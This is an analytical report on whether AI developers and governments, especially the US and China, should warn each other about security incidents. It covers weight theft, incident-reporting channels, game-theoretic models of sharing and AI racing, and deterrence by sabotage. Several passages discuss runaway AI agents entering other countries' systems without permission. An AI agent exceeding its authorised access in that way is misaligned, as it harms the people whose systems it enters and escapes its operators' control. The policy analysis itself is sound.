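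Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call, so it does nothing directly for the two states most likely to need a warning from each other. It may matter more for companies, because six of the nine that signed do not belong to the Frontier Model Forum and several compete directly with each other.

The commitment is weak. The signatories agree to strengthen existing reporting arrangements and to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They do not specify which breaches they should share or how soon, so a company that did not tell its competitors about a theft would not clearly break the commitment.

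### What the sceptics say

#### Nobody has agreed what counts

Analysts who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds for using the US–China channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shut down a hospital.

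The choice of trigger would determine whether anyone used the channel. OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, so Triolo's trigger could produce a steady flow of messages, many of them trivial. Chan's trigger would probably have excluded every publicly known AI breach of 2026. It would also exclude a theft of weights until somebody used the stolen model to do serious damage, the same gap as in California's law.

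The 1971 agreement used a general test, whether an event could create a risk of nuclear war, instead of a long list of incidents. Governments using an AI channel could similarly report an event if the other government might mistake it for an attack, or could protect people if it knew. The sender would still have to judge this under pressure, and the two governments would sometimes disagree. But the test would cover the theft of a dangerous enough model's weights early on, and would exclude a brief intrusion into a hobbyist's website.

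#### Governments may not know

A government cannot warn a rival about a breach it does not know about. Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Existing rules in both countries leave gaps, especially for stolen weights.

Elmgren and Koh accept that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries but argue against waiting for it to mature, because setting up a channel will take time. This is persuasive, since officials can agree on contacts, translations and a standard form while legislatures debate reporting laws. Until those laws exist, though, if Washington sent no warning, Beijing could not tell whether it was hiding a breach or had not heard of one.

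#### A warning can reveal weakness

A state that reports a theft admits that its developers' defences failed. It may also reveal how its intelligence services learned of the theft. Other states can also punish a country for giving a warning. After South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, other governments began banning travellers from the country within days.

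If Washington told Beijing that a criminal gang held a stolen copy of an American model's weights, Chinese intelligence officers might also try to get the copy from the gang before the Americans could seize it. If the model were better than China's own, the copy might save a Chinese developer months of work. Stolen plutonium mostly does not create this danger, because China has its own and a few more kilograms would hardly change its position. Trump has said that he does not want to share the American lead with China, according to VOA, and such a warning could accidentally give some of it away.

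Washington could reduce the risk by withholding the model's name, the gang's identity and the copy's possible location, but Chinese officials would still know there was something to look for.

#### The recipient may not believe it

A government could attack a rival and then report an accident. Chinese officials would have to consider this possibility if the United States told them that an American AI agent had entered a Chinese port by mistake. They would remember that the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and called it an accident.

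The sender can make its warning easier to believe by including facts the recipient can check, such as the agent's server addresses, the accounts it used and the times it was active. A warning that lists intrusions the recipient has not found is especially convincing, because an attacker would normally want to keep that access. An honest sender also loses nothing by offering to shut the agent down at once.

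Warnings about runaway agents are probably the best place for the US–China channel to start. The sender usually controls the agent and can help stop it, the victim can check the warning against its logs, and the warning reveals few secrets about the model. A warning about stolen weights is harder to check and tells the recipient about something it would want for itself, so the two governments will probably need some practice with easier cases before either sends one.

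## Whether competitors will share, and what the news does to a race

Supporters of a closed circle assume that competitors will warn one another voluntarily, while supporters of reporting to government mostly assume that they won't. People also disagree about whether the news is safe to pass on, since a company or state that hears of a breach may race harder in response. Economists and political scientists have built formal models of both problems. The models leave out a great deal, but they help identify the facts each argument depends on.

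### An illustration: two developers and one intruder

The numbers in this example are invented. An intruder breaks into developer A and will try developer B next. If A says nothing, B has a 40% chance of losing 100, so its expected loss is 40. A warning cuts the chance to 10% and the expected loss to 10. A loses 15 by sending the warning. Of this, 5 is damage to A's reputation and 10 is lost advantage, because the warning reveals a little about A's work and helps B avoid a setback.

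If A sent the warning, B would gain 30 and A would lose 15, so the two developers together would be better off by 15. But A gets none of the benefit, so it stays silent if the situation will never arise again.

Now suppose that breaches keep happening and that each developer is equally likely to be hit first. The two warn each other until one stays silent, after which neither warns again. In each future round, a developer is equally likely to receive a warning, in which case it gains 30, or to have to send one, in which case it loses 15. On average it gains 15 minus 7.5, or 7.5 a round.

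A therefore has to compare the 15 it would save by staying silent today with the 7.5 it would lose in every later round. If p is the chance that another round follows each one, the expected number of later rounds is p + p² + p³ and so on, which adds up to p/(1 − p). Warning pays if:

7.5 × p/(1 − p) ≥ 15

Dividing both sides by 7.5 and multiplying by (1 − p) gives p ≥ 2(1 − p), so p must be at least two-thirds. When p is two-thirds, A expects two more rounds and a total gain of 15 from them, which equals its loss from today's warning.

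Warnings are therefore harder to sustain in a race that the competitors expect to end soon. If A thinks there is only an even chance of another round, it expects to gain 7.5 from future cooperation and stays silent. If both developers know which breach will be the last, they never cooperate. Neither would warn in the last round, so neither has any cooperation to protect in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

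Whether two developers keep warning each other depends more on how many breaches are still to come than on how many months remain. Two more breaches could take two months if intruders strike monthly, or two years if they strike once a year. Frequent attacks harm both developers, but they make the habit of warning easier to sustain.

The two-thirds threshold also depends on the other assumptions:

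- If A can save 5 by leaving out details of its own work, the threshold falls to one-half.
- If B finds out about only half of A's silences, the threshold rises to four-fifths. Real silences are often hard to detect, and Amir, Levi and Livne could count only the withheld breaches that later became public.
- If intruders hit A first more than two-thirds of the time, A loses from the arrangement however long it lasts. The developer with the best model could be in this position, because intruders have the most reason to go there first.

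A penalty for silence could replace the promise of future warnings. If A were certain to be caught, any fine above 15 would persuade it to warn B even in a single round. If it had only a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed 150.

### Free-riding on a rival's security

Even firms that lose nothing when they help a competitor may not share information. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each decide how much to spend on protecting their information. More spending makes a breach less likely, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. If a firm shares what it learns, some of its spending protects the other firm as well.

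They assumed that a firm neither gains nor loses when its rival suffers a breach. They acknowledged that a firm that profited from a rival's breach would have an obvious reason to keep quiet, but left that incentive out to study less obvious obstacles. Their model therefore omits the lost advantage of 10 in the illustration.

If an outside body could set the amount of sharing and enforce it, both firms would gain. Suppose each firm would spend 10 on security without sharing, and each now passes on half of its work in a form as useful to its rival as the rival's own work. Each firm then spends about 6.7 and receives work worth about 3.3, so it is as secure as before for a third less money.

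Sharing can also make a firm more or less secure. In one example from Gordon and colleagues, a firm that would lose 100 in a breach spends 9 on its own and has a 10% chance of being breached. If its rival shares work worth 3, the firm cuts its spending to 4 and the chance still falls to 5%. In another example, the firm cuts its spending so far that the chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off, because it saves more than the increase in its expected losses. But the calculation leaves out harm to anyone outside the two firms, which could be most of the harm if somebody stole a dangerous model's weights.

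In the model, firms that can choose how much to share end up sharing nothing. If one firm shares more, its rival relies on that work and spends less on its own security. The rival then has less to offer in return, so the first firm's costs rise. Each firm can save money by sharing a little less, until neither shares anything.

Free-riding is a weaker argument against urgent warnings than against routine cooperation. In the model, sharing has no direct cost, and the sender suffers only because its rival cuts security spending. But a developer that heard about an intruder at a competitor would be more likely to raise its security spending that week than to cut it. Free-riding is a bigger threat to the slow, expensive work of finding flaws and studying attackers, which every member of a sharing group would like the others to do.

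As a remedy, Gordon and colleagues suggest that a sharing body could charge each member for the losses that the others suffer, and pay each member a fixed subsidy equal to the losses expected if everyone shared fully and spent the right amount. In the illustration, silence would raise A's expected charge from 10 to 40, so A would pay 15 to send the warning and avoid 30 in charges. But the body would have to learn about the breach. It would also have to verify each member's losses, which would be very hard after a theft of weights or research.

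In a 2002 survey, about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an information-sharing centre. The survey is old and predates most American breach-notification laws.

### When competition encourages sharing

Gal-Or and Ghose reached a more hopeful conclusion in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005) by including customers. In their model, two firms sell similar products. They first decide how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then set prices.

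Sharing information about its breaches can hurt a firm, because the news may leak and frighten its customers. Sharing also helps the firm's rival, whose customers feel safer knowing that the rival can learn from the first firm's experience. But stronger demand lets the rival raise its prices, and the first firm can then raise its own. The more alike the products are, the more both firms gain from avoiding a price war, so closer competition leads to more sharing.

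Larger firms also share more in this model, because they have more sales to gain from investing in security. When one firm shares or invests more, the other does too. If one firm commits first, both share more than they would if they decided at the same time. This suggests a large developer could start an exchange by offering useful information before anyone else has promised to.

The result depends heavily on how customers react. If one firm's sharing makes customers trust its rival less, neither firm shares anything. Firms also have less incentive to share when security costs grow with sales, because the shared information then lowers a rival's cost per customer and lets it cut prices. AI developers may well face costs like these, since a company with more users has more accounts and queries to monitor.

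The model fits confidential warnings badly, because customers can't reward a warning they never hear about. Customers might value a developer's public membership of a sharing group, but that gives the developer a reason to join, not to tell the other members about a breach. The model also describes competition without an end point. If developers are racing to build something that could put the loser out of business, slightly higher prices hardly make up for helping a rival win.

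Gal-Or and Ghose found that firms left to themselves share less than would be best for society. Letting them coordinate their security increases sharing, but still not enough, and the benefit could disappear if they used the arrangement to fix prices. Their advice is close to the position American antitrust agencies took in 2014.

### A sharing programme that lost its members

The American government has run a long test of voluntary sharing through Automated Indicator Sharing, a programme now run by CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. In 2016, the programme began letting organisations exchange indicators of compromise automatically and free of charge. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act gave its members legal protection, which removed one of the usual objections to sharing.

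The table uses figures from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. The last column includes some defensive measures as well as indicators.

| Year | All participants | Participants outside the federal government | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 155 | 1.7 million |
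| 2018 | 252 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The recovery in 2024 came mostly from one company, a security platform that joined in March and supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants. Similarly, the collapse in 2022 happened because one federal participant, which had contributed about nine million indicators, stopped sharing.

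Free-riding would produce this pattern, in which a few members give and most only receive. DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020) had already found that the information was of poor quality partly because few participants shared indicators. Delays in adopting technical standards and a staff shortage also contributed.

But free-riding does not easily explain why members left. Receiving indicators was free, so a free-rider would have stayed. The departures suggest that many members thought the information was not worth the effort of using it. In an earlier audit in 2024, The Record reported, the inspector general mostly blamed CISA for doing too little to recruit and keep members, especially those that supplied data. Members interviewed for the 2025 audit called the programme useful, but only 10 of the 135 participants the auditors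 approached gave feedback, and satisfied members may have been more likely to reply.

The recent lapses in legal protection cannot explain the decline either, because they came after the period in the table. But repeated short renewals make it hard for companies to plan long-term lawful sharing, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). In the illustration's terms, a company that doubts that its legal protection will last expects fewer rounds of cooperation.

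The programme is a poor model for sharing among frontier developers. It handles bulk technical data from organisations that may remain anonymous, so a member can't easily tell which others are withholding information. In a group as small as the Frontier Model Forum, the others would probably notice a member that never contributed, although they might not notice one that hid a single breach. Still, the programme's record shows that legal protection and a free service are not enough to make organisations share.

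### How knowledge can make a race riskier

A rival that receives a warning may use it to protect itself, but may also learn from it how close it is to the front of the race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the danger of such knowledge in a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).

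Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the resulting disaster is equally bad for every team.

Teams in the model also differ in enmity, which is how much they mind losing. A team with an enmity of 0 is as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

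The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas. These percentages are not forecasts for AI. When the maximum capability is higher, the outcome of the race depends more on skill and less on cutting corners.

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
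| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race is safest when teams don't know even their own capability, but no disclosure policy could achieve this, so the more useful comparison is between the last two columns. Public knowledge makes the race more dangerous when skill matters a lot, but it can make the race safer when skill matters less and the teams are not bitter enemies.

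A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak. The winner is usually the stronger team, so a careless winner is likely only if both are weak. When every team's capability is public, a strong leader also takes risks if its rival is close behind. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.5, while one that is ahead by only 0.1 chooses 0.1.

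### What luck changes

In that model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which luck also matters. A lead raises a state's chance of winning, and raises it more when the race is more "decisive". Under the paper's formula, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 65% when it is 6, and 95% when it is 30.

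When luck matters a lot, neither state gains much by cutting corners, and public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge. States that discover they are far apart compete less, which outweighs the danger that others discover they are close. When small leads decide the race, public knowledge is more dangerous. In a simulation with high enmity between the states, this happened once decisiveness, the degree to which a lead determines the winner, reached about 6.

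Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with history. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 it had learned that it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, but by 1965 it had built more than 1,000. In the space race, by contrast, the Soviet Union publicly proved its ability by launching Sputnik, and the Americans, who were close behind, sped up their own satellite programme.

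These cases fit the theory, but the researchers chose them to illustrate it, so they do not test it. The missile race is also a better example of false information than of ignorance. A report of stolen weights could have a similar effect if it exaggerated what the thief had gained.

It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be more decisive when developers understand how extra investment turns into progress. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes research showing that models improve fairly predictably with more computing power, which points towards a decisive race. But luck still matters if an unexpected research idea can overturn a lead. The race is close if Dario Amodei is right that American frontier developers are only a few months apart. News about capabilities is most dangerous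 when a race is both decisive and close.

### Theft in simulated races

Researchers have also watched people play through such races. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which players act as governments and AI companies. The sessions ran from September 2020 to July 2024 and took almost 200 hours in total. Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events. Companies in the game generally ended up racing each other, and they often stressed safety to governments while giving it lower priority internally.

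Teams often reached the most powerful form of AI at the same time, which fits poorly with models that assume a single winner. When one side seemed to be winning, the losing side often used military force to stop it from deploying its system. Cooperation was difficult and usually needed government intervention. Deception remained common even after players agreed to slow down.

The findings come from what three people who ran the sessions recalled to an independent interviewer. One purpose of the game was to make players aware of catastrophic risks from AI, which may have influenced its design and what the organisers remembered. Players also risk nothing real when they steal. The games are reasonable evidence that people who imagine themselves in a race think of theft quickly, but they can't show how often real states or companies would steal. The recollections also don't show whether announcing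 a theft made players more reckless. Testing that would require comparing similar games in which the victim did and did not announce the theft.

### "A third party has our weights"

None of the race models includes a theft that someone can reveal or hide. Applying the models to such a theft requires separating the effects of the theft itself from the effects of the news about it.

The theft itself can bring a competitor close to the leader. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with all capabilities public, if a thief cuts the lead of a developer with an enmity of 1 from 0.5 to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 90%. But the victim can lower its safety level as soon as it discovers the theft, whether or not it tells anyone, so secrecy prevents only the reactions of other developers.

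Some of those developers might conclude that they had fallen behind and start cutting corners. Others might develop more carefully because they discovered that they were too far behind to catch up. In the models, the reaction depends on what the developers believed before, so there is no general answer.

A copy of the weights is also less useful in a race than the assumed gap of 0.1 implies. Pilz and colleagues explain that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls over time, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But falling costs also help the largest investors build better models, so they usually stay ahead. A criminal gang with stolen weights and little computing power could do serious harm, but it would not be competing to build the next model.

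A state with its own researchers and data centres could gain more. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two. They leave espionage out of their model, but in one extension of it, both sides take less care if the loser of the race can also cause a disaster, because each benefits less from its own precautions. A thief that runs a dangerous AI model carelessly creates this problem even if it never takes the lead.

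Theft might conceivably reduce the risk in a race between bitter enemies. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of risky technology races, finds that a capable state that is behind may use a technology before learning how to make it safe, to make up for its weakness. If theft lets it catch up, it has less need to take that risk. This is a poor argument for tolerating theft, since a stolen AI model might not come with the knowledge needed to run it safely.

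A theft could also undermine a deal between competitors. *The IAEA Solution* describes one in which a leader shares some of its discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue a risky technology. The deal depends on the size of the gap between them. A laggard that had already stolen the leader's best work would have less reason to accept. If the leader didn't know about the theft and kept making offers, it might give away more and get nothing in return.

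These arguments favour careful wording more than silence. A victim could describe the attacks to expect from a stolen model without publishing the model's test scores. It could also say what the thief lacks, if it knows. A rival might be less alarmed to learn that the thief had taken one finished model but not the methods needed to train its successor.

### "This is how they got in"

Details of how the intruder got in are much safer to share. Unless the flaw was in software the victim built itself, they reveal little about how good anyone's models are, so the danger that Armstrong and colleagues describe hardly applies.

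Sharing how a thief got in could make the race safer by preventing more thefts. If the other developers close the same gap in their defences, the thief can't use it to take a second model or to catch up with the leader. Sharing could also make the race more dangerous, mainly because a developer that saves money on security by using a rival's findings could spend the savings on moving faster, but this effect is probably small.

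Anthropic stopped its cyber tests after OpenAI's statement of July 2026, which was more cautious than the race models would suggest. Outsiders cannot tell whether any competitor also hurried its next model. But OpenAI could have warned its competitors about the leaky test without mentioning its unreleased model.

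## How the question differs for states and companies

A California developer deciding whether to warn a nearby competitor of a security breach is in a very different position from the US government deciding whether to warn the Chinese government. Several arguments that hold for companies fail for states, and vice versa, though race models treat the two decisions much alike.

### A court over both rivals

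OpenAI and Anthropic answer to the same courts, regulators and police. Congress can order both to report a theft, protect them from lawsuits over what they report, and fine either one if it fails to report. If one misuses a confidential warning, the other can sue for breach of contract or theft of trade secrets. They can therefore exchange warnings without trusting each other much.

No one can fine the United States or China for failing to disclose a breach, as a regulator can fine a company. Treaties can create duties to warn, but a state that ignores such a duty usually loses only its reputation and the other side's cooperation. A state's main reason to disclose therefore has to be the hope of receiving warnings in future.

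The rivals' nationality matters as much as whether they are companies or states. OpenAI and DeepSeek are both companies, but OpenAI would struggle to enforce an American judgment in China. American prosecutors can mostly prosecute only people they can arrest, such as the former Google engineer whom they indicted in 2024 for passing AI trade secrets to two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). France and Germany are states, but they answer to a common court. EU law requires their cybersecurity authorities to tell other affected members about serious cross-border incidents, and the European Commission can sue a government that doesn't apply the law.

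### A rival that may be the thief

American companies seldom break into each other's systems on purpose, because the people responsible could go to prison, whereas intelligence services break into foreign companies as part of their job. The Cipher Brief opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that Beijing has strong reasons to steal American models before their release, because they could strengthen its armed forces and hackers. Beijing could also tamper with models intended for American infrastructure or defence. China has reason to be suspicious too, since documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA had broken into the servers of Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company.

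Warning the thief protects nobody and reveals which intrusion the victim has noticed. Companies run this risk too, as Hugging Face did when it suspected a frontier developer, but they mostly risk warning someone whose software has misbehaved. A government contractor may also have stolen the model without the foreign ministry's knowledge. A private complaint might then get the ministry to stop the contractor, although the ministry could just as easily protect it.

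### The disclosure dilemma

A government often learns about a breach abroad from an informant, an intercepted message or its own hacking. Suppose an American informant inside a criminal gang reports that the gang has stolen a Chinese developer's model. Beijing may not believe a warning from Washington without evidence, but including the evidence may allow the gang to identify the informant.

*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) studies this problem in nuclear politics. States often want to expose another state's violation of international rules but hold back because they might reveal how they found out. The paper proposes that states share their intelligence with an international organisation that can keep it secret, analyse it and act on it. For example, a government might give satellite pictures of a suspicious building to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose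 inspectors could then ask to visit and publish only what they found themselves.

Carnegie and Carson compiled data on intelligence disclosures and examined all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that as the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, its members shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The fall in undeclared facilities is harder to attribute to secrecy alone, because the agency also gained stronger inspection powers in the 1990s and the Cold War had ended.

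With this remedy, however, states that supply intelligence gain influence over the organisation, and secrecy conflicts with its commitment to openness. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing is risky for both spies and inspectors but considers it essential to checking whether states keep arms-control agreements. The risk to inspectors became clear in the late 1990s, when American intelligence reportedly used UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping, which damaged the inspectors' claim to be neutral.

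AI has no equivalent of the IAEA. The nearest body is probably the international network of AI safety institutes, the government organisations that test advanced models. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, sorts information by whether it belongs to a company and whether a leak would help someone to build or misuse a powerful model. By these criteria, Britain and the United States should not by default give the network detailed reports of cyber incidents at frontier developers, because a leak could show thieves where a developer is weak.

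Thurnherr acknowledges that sharing the reports would build trust and give other countries time to prepare for misuse of a stolen model. As a compromise, Thurnherr suggests sharing less detailed versions with the network and perhaps the full reports with particular allies. Even this would leave out China, which was not among the network's founding members.

The dilemma is smaller when a state warns its own developers. The Cipher Brief article recommends that American intelligence agencies warn developers about foreign hackers through both classified and unclassified channels. Employees with security clearances could hear the evidence, while their colleagues would receive only the addresses to block. A state that reports a theft from its own developer may avoid the dilemma entirely, because it can rely on the developer's logs. Companies occasionally face the dilemma too. For example, a security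 firm with a researcher undercover in a criminal forum has to protect that researcher, but it can at least give the evidence to the police.

### Which laws restrain whom

Competing companies may worry about antitrust law when they share information, but it doesn't apply to messages between governments. Secrecy law applies to both companies and governments. An American official may not simply hand classified intelligence to a Chinese diplomat, and a developer that works for the Pentagon may not describe a classified system to a rival. However, a president can remove this obstacle the same day by declassifying the information, a power companies don't have.

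Export-control law covers technical knowledge as well as goods, so an email to a Chinese developer can count as an export. American rules generally exempt published information, so a developer may find it legally simpler to publish a warning than to send it to one Chinese company. The rules on hacking tools also exempt information exchanged to report a flaw or respond to a cyber incident. Sharing a list of server addresses should therefore cause little trouble, but explaining how the developer trained the stolen model might break the rules. The government faces the same rules in principle, but it can issue the export licence itself.

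### Lost customers and sabotage

A company that discloses a theft may lose customers, employees and part of its lead. A government has to consider whether a rival might attack it or its AI industry.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a theory of deterrence on this fear. They call the theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

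The argument begins with a state that tries to be the first to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Its rivals have good reason to stop the project before it succeeds, because every country would be in danger if the state lost control of the AI, and the state could dominate every other country if it kept control.

States also have the means to sabotage each other's AI projects. Insiders could corrupt the training data, hackers could interfere with a data centre's cooling, and missiles could destroy the building. Burying the data centre would make it three to five times slower to build and cost several hundred billion dollars, and it would not keep out spies or hackers. Each state therefore expects sabotage if it tries to dominate the others, and holds back. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position.

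One proposed ladder of possible attacks starts with spying on developers' messages and devices. The next rung is stealing model weights or secretly damaging training runs, followed by open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, then physical strikes, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

On this view, a government that finds an intruder in a developer's network needs to know what the intruder took and whether it damaged anything. The government may also be reluctant to tell a rival government about the theft of an exceptionally powerful model, because the news could make the developer a target for sabotage. But if the intruder was a criminal or another company's runaway agent, the two governments may suspect each other if the breach isn't disclosed.

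Deterrence depends on clear signals, which much of this sabotage would not send. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend secret cyberattacks partly because training runs are already unpredictable, which helps disguise the damage. A victim that mistakes sabotage for an ordinary bug has no reason to hold back next time, and one that makes the opposite mistake may retaliate against a country that did nothing.

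The theory also requires each state to recognise a dangerous project in time, which is difficult because the same data centre could run a chatbot one month and train a far more powerful model the next. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this, and want states to make their escalation ladders clear to one another and accept inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was following agreed limits. They describe such inspections as still speculative. They argue well that states have more to fear from one another than companies do, but are less convincing when they argue that this fear would prevent conflict.

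### Keeping a flaw for use

A state may also discover a weakness in systems that belong to other people. If an American agency finds a software flaw that is not publicly known, it can either tell the maker, so the maker can repair it, or keep the flaw secret and use it to break into foreign computers. Officials make this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which an "equity" is an agency's interest in the outcome.

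The U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) sets out how agencies decide whether to disclose a security flaw. The agency that found the flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, which notifies the other agencies within one business day. They have five business days to say whether they have an interest and whether they agree with the first agency's recommendation. If they disagree, they try to settle the matter among themselves and then take it to a review board, which decides by majority vote if it can't reach a consensus. The board includes the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon, as well as departments more concerned with protecting systems or with trade, such as Homeland Security, Treasury and Commerce.

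Board members consider how widely people use the product, how likely an attacker is to find the flaw, how much harm it could do, and what the United States would learn by exploiting it. The policy favours telling the maker unless there is "a demonstrable, overriding interest" in keeping the flaw secret. Every year, the board reconsiders each flaw it has kept secret.

A state that keeps software flaws secret for its own use risks having them stolen, as happened to the NSA with a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The agency reportedly exploited the flaw for about five years and told Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen its hacking tools. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's tool in April, and in May the WannaCry attack, which the United States blamed on North Korea, used it to lock computers around the world that lacked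 the fix.

Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy in the Obama White House, argues in *After the Flood* (2026) that a coming wave of AI-discovered flaws demands changes to how the government decides which ones to keep secret. An agency that keeps a flaw secret is betting that nobody else will find it soon. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how the researcher Himanshu Anand reported a serious flaw in an online shop and learned that ten people had reported it before him within six weeks. That flaw may have been unusually easy to find, so the case is weaker evidence of how soon others would find the obscure flaws that spies value most.

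*The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports Google figures showing that monthly disclosures of software flaws doubled from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, but that attackers are known to have exploited only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed that year. Most flaws would do little harm if an agency kept them secret, but an agency keeps the ones that are useful for breaking in, and criminals want those too.

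The US government can now tell makers about flaws in their products faster. Its Gold Eagle clearinghouse passes on flaws discovered by AI through a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. The Pentagon helps manage the clearinghouse and also sits on the board that can vote to keep a flaw secret, so companies may hesitate to report an unfixed flaw to the clearinghouse.

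The equities process covers flaws in products but not badly configured machines, so it would not have applied to the misconfigured environment behind Anthropic's incidents. If the NSA noticed that a foreign developer had left a server open, the policy would not require anyone to consider warning the developer.

A state that finds a flaw in a rival's product may have to choose between reporting it and using it to break in. A company does not face this dilemma, because it cannot lawfully break in. Google's Project Zero, for example, routinely reports flaws to Microsoft and Apple. Companies that find flaws to sell to governments are an exception, because they can no longer sell a flaw once the maker has fixed it.

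### Six Chinese companies

On 8 September 2026, the United States publicly accused companies in a rival state, China, of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from versions of the American models Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It alleged that they hid behind resellers known as "transfer stations" and spread their requests across many providers so that no single provider would see the whole operation.

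The advisory carried the Clear label, which allows anyone to read it. It needed to reach cloud companies and resellers, which could see parts of the traffic that the developers could not, and a private message to Beijing would not have informed them. The agencies urged developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare what they saw. They also advised developers to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspected distillation, so that the copier would gain less. This is a mild form of sabotage against a competitor, carried out by companies on government advice, so companies as well as states need to fear sabotage.

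The advisory accused China. It said the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", and it did not ask for China's help or offer evidence in confidence. Officials may have based this judgement on intelligence they did not want to reveal, which would be another case of the disclosure dilemma. Some of the detail that outsiders can check looks careless. The advisory says DeepSeek copied several models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but one of them is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025. The agencies' dates therefore cannot be right, though DeepSeek may have copied that model later.

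The advisory followed months of growing pressure from Washington. In April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, issued a memorandum accusing entities based mainly in China of industrial-scale distillation. A State Department cable, reported by TechRadar, told American diplomats to raise the issue with foreign governments. The two governments also discussed it in private. Reuters has reported that Chinese officials defended distillation in talks with the Americans in July. The advisory therefore replaced a private notice about these six companies' campaigns more than it replaced private discussion as a whole.

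China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the allegations had no basis in fact or law (*Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). It argued that distillation was a neutral technique that developers everywhere used, and that American companies had themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models. It accused Washington of using its security agencies to protect a monopoly and to support unfair restrictions on where customers could use American models. The ministry offered talks on equal terms but promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

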